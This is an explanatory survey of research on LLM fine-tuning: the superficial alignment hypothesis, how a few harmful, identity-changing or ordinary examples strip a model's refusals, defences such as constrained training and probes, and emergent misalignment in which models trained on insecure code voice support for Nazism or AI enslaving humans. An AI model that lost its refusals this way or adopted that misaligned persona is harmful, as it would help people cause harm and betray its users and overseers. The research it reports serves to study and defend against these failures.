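One of the math problems was to find the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out the cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894. The chat version gave the right total, $694. The new output layer was enough to make the model work through the order item by item, but not to make it add the costs correctly.

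Much of alignment, apparently including all of its effect on refusing plainly harmful requests, therefore requires no change in how the model processes text. This doesn't mean that a few examples are enough to teach it. The model's output layer has about 131 million weights, and the researchers trained that layer on the chat version's full probabilities, which carry far more information than example replies do.

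LIMA's thousand examples helped much less with math and truthfulness, and they made the model more harmful than the base model. Only 13 examples paired a harmful or offensive prompt with a response that refused at least in part. In Zhou and colleagues' own test, LIMA replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The other 987 examples show an assistant doing what the user asks, and the model may have learned to do that for harmful requests too.

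### How much information tuning has to supply

It is somewhat arbitrary to call one layer superficial and the rest deep. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information instead. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can also use a model's weights, without counting them towards its length, the complexity is

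$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the score to reach, θ is the model's weights, and P is a program of length len(P) bits. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, which gives an upper limit on its length. Some contained a prompt, others a set of training examples or a LoRA addition to the weights. The researchers used the model to compress the text, so words it could easily predict took up very little space.

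On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, none of the three base models solved more than 30 percent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a hundred words of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on a measure of overlap with reference translations.

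The researchers also applied their methods to a copy of the smaller Olmo 3 with random weights instead of pretrained ones. This copy never solved more than 1.1 percent of the math problems, while the pretrained model reached 67.6 percent. This is strong evidence that the ability depends on pretraining, because both models were adapted with the same data and methods.

Getting the last few points can take a far longer program than getting most of them. The math score of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, stopped rising only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself, though the researchers may have missed a shorter one. After the developers' full post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, so a short program could reach nearly all of the model's ability. The best score also rose, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent,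 which suggests that post-training may have added ability as well as making it accessible. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could account for part of both effects.

### Skills and facts that need more data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that LIMA's test measured chat style more than ability. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 math problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and the math copy solved 46.5 percent. They then gave GPT-4o the instructions from the LIMA study and had it compare the two copies' replies to the same problems. It preferred the LIMA copy's reply 84.4 percent of the time and the math copy's 0.24 percent. A judge of this kind can prefer a model that is usually wrong, so LIMA's win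 rates are weaker evidence of anything except style.

They also tuned models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. In the tasks where they sorted the errors by type, formatting improved little after the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

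$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant b depends on the model and the task. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, and a model that solved 40 percent of the problems would solve 46 percent after training on twice as many examples. The law has to fail at some point, since accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, but a thousand examples were far too few to reach that point.

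Tuning can also teach new facts, though not very reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's knowledge cutoff and trained the model on a question about each. They then asked related questions that needed one more step, such as who is the father of the singer with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The base model's score on these rose from 12 to 37 percent. A copy first trained on older multi-step questions went from 27 to 55 percent. Both versions often got the events themselves wrong. These results show that tuning is not limited to what pretraining supplied, though the words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis allow for some new knowledge.

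A model can also pick up an assistant's style from a large dataset without gaining knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online or collected for research. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The tuned model's style was close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the tuned model also used one 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the base model. But the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 percent. Training on 6,000 examples aimed at that kind of question raised it to 27 percent, not far from ChatGPT's 31.

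Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped much more than training on additional ChatGPT replies. Like Zhou and colleagues, they conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining. The two groups disagree about what good ratings show, because the raters in Gudibande's study failed to notice when a confident answer was false.

### The dispute over dataset size

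In the largest direct comparison of dataset sizes, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models. For three base models with about 7 billion parameters, training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage in accuracy over training on 1,000 from the same datasets. The curation that Zhou and colleagues had stressed did not seem to help either. LIMA's examples gave no substantial gains over random samples of the same size from Alpaca and UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations.

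The probability that the base model already assigned to the training text best predicted success in these experiments. The model tended to improve more when the text was more predictable, and this mattered more than whether the examples resembled the test questions. That fits the odds calculation, in which training works fastest on behaviour that the model is already likely to show.

Other experiments, several with small models, did find gains from larger datasets. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving as its instruction data grew, especially in math, and concludes that general-purpose models need large datasets. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily as the number of selected examples rose from 10,000 to 50,000. In *DS²-Instruct*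 (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved on specialised subjects as its data grew from 1,000 to 6,000 examples, and among Qwen models, larger ones benefited less from tuning. The larger models may have learned more of these subjects in pretraining. But Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gained more from extra data, so it is unclear whether models will need less data as they grow.

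Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, calls the hypothesis wrong in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests, but argues that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. He points to base models that learn to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on math problems, then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. Developers now invest heavily in this stage. By his figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 percent of what pretraining took, and the share has grown since. Lambert describes post-training as drawing out the base model's potential, but he expects this to hold only for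 light tuning in future.

Defenders of small datasets reply that such datasets can also bring out reasoning. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on 817 math problems with detailed solutions. It scored 57.1 percent on problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition, while earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5 percent. The researchers say such a result requires that the model learned the relevant math in pretraining and has room to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The examples then show the model how to use that room.

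The dataset was small, but making it took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models to discard those that were too easy. A developer may find it easier to collect 100,000 ordinary examples than 817 selected this way.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics differently, arguing that Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert misread the hypothesis as a promise that a few examples will bring a model to its best possible score. On their reading, the hypothesis is only that a pretrained model needs little additional information to do well, and gaining the last few points may take any amount. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis less useful to a developer, who usually wants the best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

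The claim that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining has held up fairly well, except for new facts and probably long reasoning. A small dataset is enough mainly to shape how a model replies, including its format, its tone and whether it complies with a request at all.

### A few bad examples

An attacker may want to change those same things. The odds calculation is the same for harmful and helpful behaviour. Pretraining data includes scams, abuse and dangerous advice, so a base model has some odds of producing them, and bad examples raise those odds. The 30 dialogues that changed how LIMA handled conversations made up less than 3 percent of its training data. Thirty bad examples might change a different habit just as much.

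The limits of small datasets apply to attackers too. A few hundred examples can probably make a model willing to help with a crime much more easily than they can teach it how to commit one. This limit offers little protection when the base model has already learned a good deal about the subject.

Developers' safety training may be easy to undo for the same reason it is easy to add. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as both central to alignment and a key point of attack. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety.

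## How further fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

A company that wants its own chatbot usually starts from an existing instruct model and trains it further on its own records or a public dataset. This can weaken the model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B at first declined to explain how to rob a bank, but answered with a numbered plan after training on 1,600 ordinary examples from Alpaca. It still declined after the same amount of training on school math problems.

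### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models whose developers had put a lot of work into safety, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. One set of training data paired 10 to 100 openly harmful requests with answers that complied. Another had ten conversations with no harmful content that gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. The rest was ordinary data: Alpaca, Databricks' similar Dolly dataset, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images.

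The models were tested on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. None of these requests were in the training data. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | Llama 2 7B Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
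| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures vary because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. For the identity examples, the instructions told the model to be obedient during both training and testing. Given the same instructions, the original models gave no replies with the worst score, so the training caused the worst-scoring replies that appeared afterward.

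Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples to weaken its refusals cost less than $0.20, and Llama 2 needed only five training steps. With so few examples, the training must mainly have made the models more likely to use what they had already learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning on the ordinary datasets weakened refusals less, but it matters more to a company with no bad intentions. In further runs on Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, while extra passes through the data did not always do so. The models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with others. Qi, Zeng and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the developers' safety data covered these subjects less well or because of pretraining.

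A model with weakened refusals complies with more harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts.

### Newer models

Cao and colleagues found that the effect persisted three years later. They fine-tuned eight instruct models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families. They used Alpaca, Dolly, a set of coding instructions, the GSM8K math problems and a set of medical exam questions, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the model they came from.

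The kind of data made a large difference. On the seven main models, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals by that much in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and the coding instructions in 15. Compliance rose by a median of 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for coding. Math problems and exam questions changed it by only a few points, except in OLMo 2 13B, where the math problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. These mostly small changes don't fit well with earlier research, cited in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), that found examples with lists or math formats to be among the most damaging.

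The effect also varied by model. Where LoRA training weakened refusals, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7 percent to between 34 and 59 percent, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent. Repeating a run with another seed could change the result by up to 26 percentage points. A company that tests one fine-tuned model therefore cannot assume that another trained the same way on the same data will be as safe.

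Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on a hundred Alpaca examples was enough to weaken the models' refusals. They gave the fine-tuned models the same 330 requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used, and had another model judge whether the replies were unsafe.

| Share of unsafe replies | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
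|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues first trained both models on about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals, which reduced unsafe replies to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the share of unsafe replies to 59.6 percent for Llama and 67.5 percent for Qwen.

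Their full fine-tuning was harsh, with five passes through the data at a fairly high learning rate. Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and a company would probably notice such a large drop. But Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models at less than half the learning rate, and those models still complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests.

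Results for specialised models that developers have released are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference, with seven of the medical models committing fewer safety violations. Specialised training does not necessarily weaken refusals, and the results for exam questions suggest that the format of the data may be part of the reason.

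### Refusal in the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. Conversely, when they gave the chat model the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 51.5 percent of the time.

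The probability of a whole reply shows why this makes refusals fragile. For a request x and a harmful reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2, \ldots, y_n \mid x, y_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the reply follows it with a probability of 0.9. The model then gives the reply about once in 1,100 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the first token's probability to 0.5 and leaves the other probability unchanged, the model gives the reply 45 percent of the time.

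Qi, Panda and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, because the model had initially given the openings of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so the loss was highest there.

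Ordinary instruction data may have a similar effect, because its responses usually start answering straight away. The ten identity examples fit this explanation too, since some of them trained the model to begin by agreeing. But worked solutions to math problems also start straight away, and training on them left most models' refusals intact. None of these experiments tested why, but the model may learn to answer straight away only when a request resembles those in its training data, and harmful requests look more like Alpaca's instructions than like math problems.

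Guo and colleagues found further support for the explanation, but also a limit to it. They made Llama models that had lost their refusals begin each reply with an apology. Unsafe replies fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in a model that had received extra safety training on 10,000 examples, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in a model trained on 256 such examples. The opening of a reply therefore does not fully determine whether it is safe.

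### Forgetting

The model might instead have forgotten which requests are harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause in 2023, along with a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, but did not test either explanation. Cao and colleagues tested for forgetting by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

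The probe gives each request a score. The researchers measured how far apart it kept the two kinds of request:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{typical spread of scores within each kind}}$$

All 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests, still held the information that a request was harmful. At the last token of the request, the probe's d′ was between 0.97 and 1.13 times its value in the original model, so the probe worked about as well as before.

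The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. In models with weakened refusals, the median value there was 0.38, compared with 0.87 in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87. For example, after Alpaca training, one model complied with a request for tools to scrape email addresses. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, this request rose from 0.84 to 0.90 when measured at the end of the request, but fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end of the template.

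This is strong evidence against forgetting as the main cause, and it fits the explanation based on first tokens. But some of the distinction may have been lost, because in models with weakened refusals, the median value at the end of the request was 0.84 for harmful requests from sources the probe had not seen. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues copied internal vectors from a model that refused into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time, and measured how far the first token shifted back towards refusal. Copying the last layer's vector removed 96.9 percent of the difference between the two models on this measure. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause, but its vector almost directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal whichever layer was responsible. Cao and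 colleagues found that models with and without weakened refusals begin to differ much earlier, between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the layers.

Forgetting may matter more after longer training. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model had lost much more than its refusals. It scored 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

### Overlap with the new task

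If the same weights serve both refusals and the new task, training for the task could damage refusals directly. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by calculating the direction in which each Alpaca example would move the model's weights and comparing it with the direction for harmful examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose directions were least similar to the harmful one. The model gave unsafe replies to 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after training on 100 random examples. With a second way of choosing the examples, the figure was 66.7 percent. Overlap therefore makes the damage worse, but most of the damage occurs even when there is little overlap.

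Researchers propose that refusals depend on a few directions in the weights to which the output is very sensitive. They measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a refusal and of a correct answer to a science question. A single direction accounted for 49 percent of the sensitivity they measured for refusals and 27 percent for science. After training on 100 examples, the peak sensitivity in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. This could explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals more than knowledge. But the sensitivity rose as refusals were lost, so the rise may be another effect of the training and not the cause of the loss.

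A defence that froze the weights responsible for safety would need those weights to be separate from the rest. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, concludes in its title that they are not. If so, freezing them would also make it harder for the model to learn the new task.

### Keeping and restoring refusals

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it helped in every case but never restored the original level of safety. Adding 250 of these safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the share of replies with the worst score from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the original model. When the training data contained 100 openly harmful examples, adding 100 safety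 examples cut the share from 91.8 to 23.0 percent.

Guo and colleagues got better results from safety training after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe replies to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, though one model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. The test for unsafe replies used only harmful requests, so a model that had also started refusing harmless ones would get the same result. A company that uses this method should test for both unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests.

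Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training itself. Their method limits how far fine-tuning can move the first five tokens of a reply. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the response pulls on the weights in the same way. Their version multiplies the pull of token t by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. At the start of training the two models are the same, so the weight is 1. As the tuned model makes a token more probable than the original did, the weight falls towards zero, and it falls faster when β is large. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight is about 0.02 with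 a β of 2 and 0.89 with a β of 0.1. At that point, training barely raises the probability of the second to fifth tokens any further, but it continues to raise the probability of later ones.

These results are for Llama 2 7B Chat. The task score measures overlap with reference answers for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for math.

| Training data | Harmful replies, ordinary training | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, constrained |
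|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint barely reduced performance on summaries and queries. On math, it removed about a quarter of the gain from ordinary training and improved safety only slightly, because this data had hardly weakened refusals. With a Gemma model of similar size, it reduced performance on the tasks by almost nothing. The method suits a company that wants to keep its model safe, or a provider that runs the training for its customers, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from using ordinary training.

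Developers can also train a model to keep its refusals before they release it. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent before this training. The model also refused harmful requests more reliably after fine-tuning on ordinary data than it would have without this training, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it comply.

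Fine-tuning with LoRA also partly protects refusals. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA training on 100 examples kept the share of unsafe replies below 5 percent in the two ordinary instruct models, but the share reached 11.0 and 24.5 percent in the two Llama models with extra safety training. After 5,000 examples, the share was between 9 and 59 percent across all their models. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA often failed to protect refusals when models were trained on 1,600 examples.

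Fine-tuning mostly preserves the model's information about which requests are harmful, so a company could also use a probe to detect harmful requests and block them before the model answers. Cao and colleagues' probe, trained on the original model, correctly classified at least 97.7 percent of their own test requests in every fine-tuned version. It did much worse on harmful requests from other sources, flagging only 27 to 51 percent of them even in the original models, so a company would need to calibrate it on a much wider range of requests. Testing the fine-tuned model's refusals directly is simpler but would miss a backdoor that switches them off.

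## How narrow training data can change general conduct

In emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned model gives unsolicited dangerous advice or hostile opinions on subjects not covered in the training data.

### The insecure code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security. Each request was paired with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming requests.

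The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

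The researchers had selected the eight questions. On a wider set of 48 that they fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6 percent, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

In the most informative comparison, the insecure code was the same, but the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intention behind the examples, since an assistant seems malicious if it secretly adds flaws to a user's program but helpful if it writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it.

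The insecure-code model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so its misalignment was not simply a failure to refuse. The researchers trained another model to comply with such requests, and it did, but it was not broadly misaligned. A company that checks a fine-tuned model only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The effect does not depend on earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen base model on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the instruct version did. However, the base model answered everything with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a small web application. Some answers were then hard to classify. For example, a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a misaligned reply.

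Other researchers have produced the effect, at rates of up to 40 percent, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

### What a single rate leaves out

Most later studies kept the original questions and scoring. Domingues and colleagues criticise this practice because the result depends on a few questions, the judge and the cutoffs, and because one number does not show what kind of harm a model does. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, it compares the rate r before and after fine-tuning:

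$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model deceives on 20 percent of items before training and 60 percent after, the rate has risen by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the shift is 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model misbehaves on every item after training.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. The usual eight questions measured the overall size of the change fairly well (rank correlation 0.84) but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score still rose by 0.18.

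Susceptibility varied widely between models, from an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models changed least, which does not fit well with Betley and colleagues' impression that the effect is clearest in the most recent models. Some of Ministral's bad answers may be mistakes, because it also lost almost seven points on tests of ability. Another training method might change Qwen3.8 more, because its unusual design meant that LoRA reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. Each combination of model and data also had only one training run.

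### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

One explanation is that, to predict pretraining text by many kinds of author, a model has to represent what kind of person is writing. Bad advice on one subject is evidence of a reckless or malicious author. If fine-tuning on such advice makes the model more likely to write as that kind of author, its answers on every subject will change.

Nadaf tested this in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same response after two different system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal vectors came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised the differences as four directions for each of four subjects, one of which was code. The directions for different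 subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its internal vectors. If the columns of a matrix U hold the directions, each vector h becomes

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

so the model can no longer represent anything along them. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 27.7 percent misaligned answers. With the directions removed, the rate was 0.0 percent, and with the same number of random directions removed it was 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, which had never seen the bad advice, had the opposite effect. Misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, from zero to 45.4 percent, while nearly all answers stayed coherent. A random addition of the same strength had no such effect.

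This is good evidence that the directions exist before fine-tuning and can cause misalignment. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The model may have become unable to play any bad character, which would make the result less specific than it looks. Removing the directions after training, while the model was answering, eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may contribute to misalignment once the model has learned it.

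The comparison with teaching requests did not replicate in this smaller model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while training on the teaching version led to them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Nadaf did find that the first training step moved probabilities further towards misaligned answers for the insecure code than for the teaching version, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the movement common to both.

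### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona makes an ordinary kind of generalisation sound mysterious. In their account, a model behaves badly on a new prompt to the extent that the prompt resembles the training prompts. They measured resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training:

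$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \bar{h})$$

Here $h_x$ is the model's internal vector for prompt $x$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector for the training prompts. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The researchers took 822 prompts from real conversations, choosing ones that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers fell as the distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker, since the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer that worked best. But they could make the prediction without access to the fine-tuned model.

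The format of the training data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues wrote the same content as requests for advice and as programming tasks, and the misalignment rate was 52.5 percent lower on average with the programming format. This fits their account, because the test questions look more like requests for advice. So does Betley and colleagues' observation that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply with Python strings.

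*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. The researchers recorded a model's internal vectors for a set of questions before fine-tuning, and used them to predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The more a question's vector overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. The researchers also trained models on chemistry answers written by people. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did so to a lesser degree.

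### Where the explanations conflict

Different kinds of bad data can cause different internal changes, which suggests that they don't all strengthen one evil persona. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model by comparing its internal vectors for misaligned and aligned answers. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised them to 15.3 percent.

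Researchers also told the original models to act evil. Those models gave harmful answers too, but the harmfulness was not consistently related to how far the questions were from the training data. Fine-tuning therefore differs from making a model play a character that behaves the same way everywhere.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found evidence for a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice, then ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how strongly they pushed the internal vectors towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

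| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test had only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effect is large for two of the three copies. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found that models trained on advice change in similar ways, so the result does not refute their findings. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on insecure code would be a better test.

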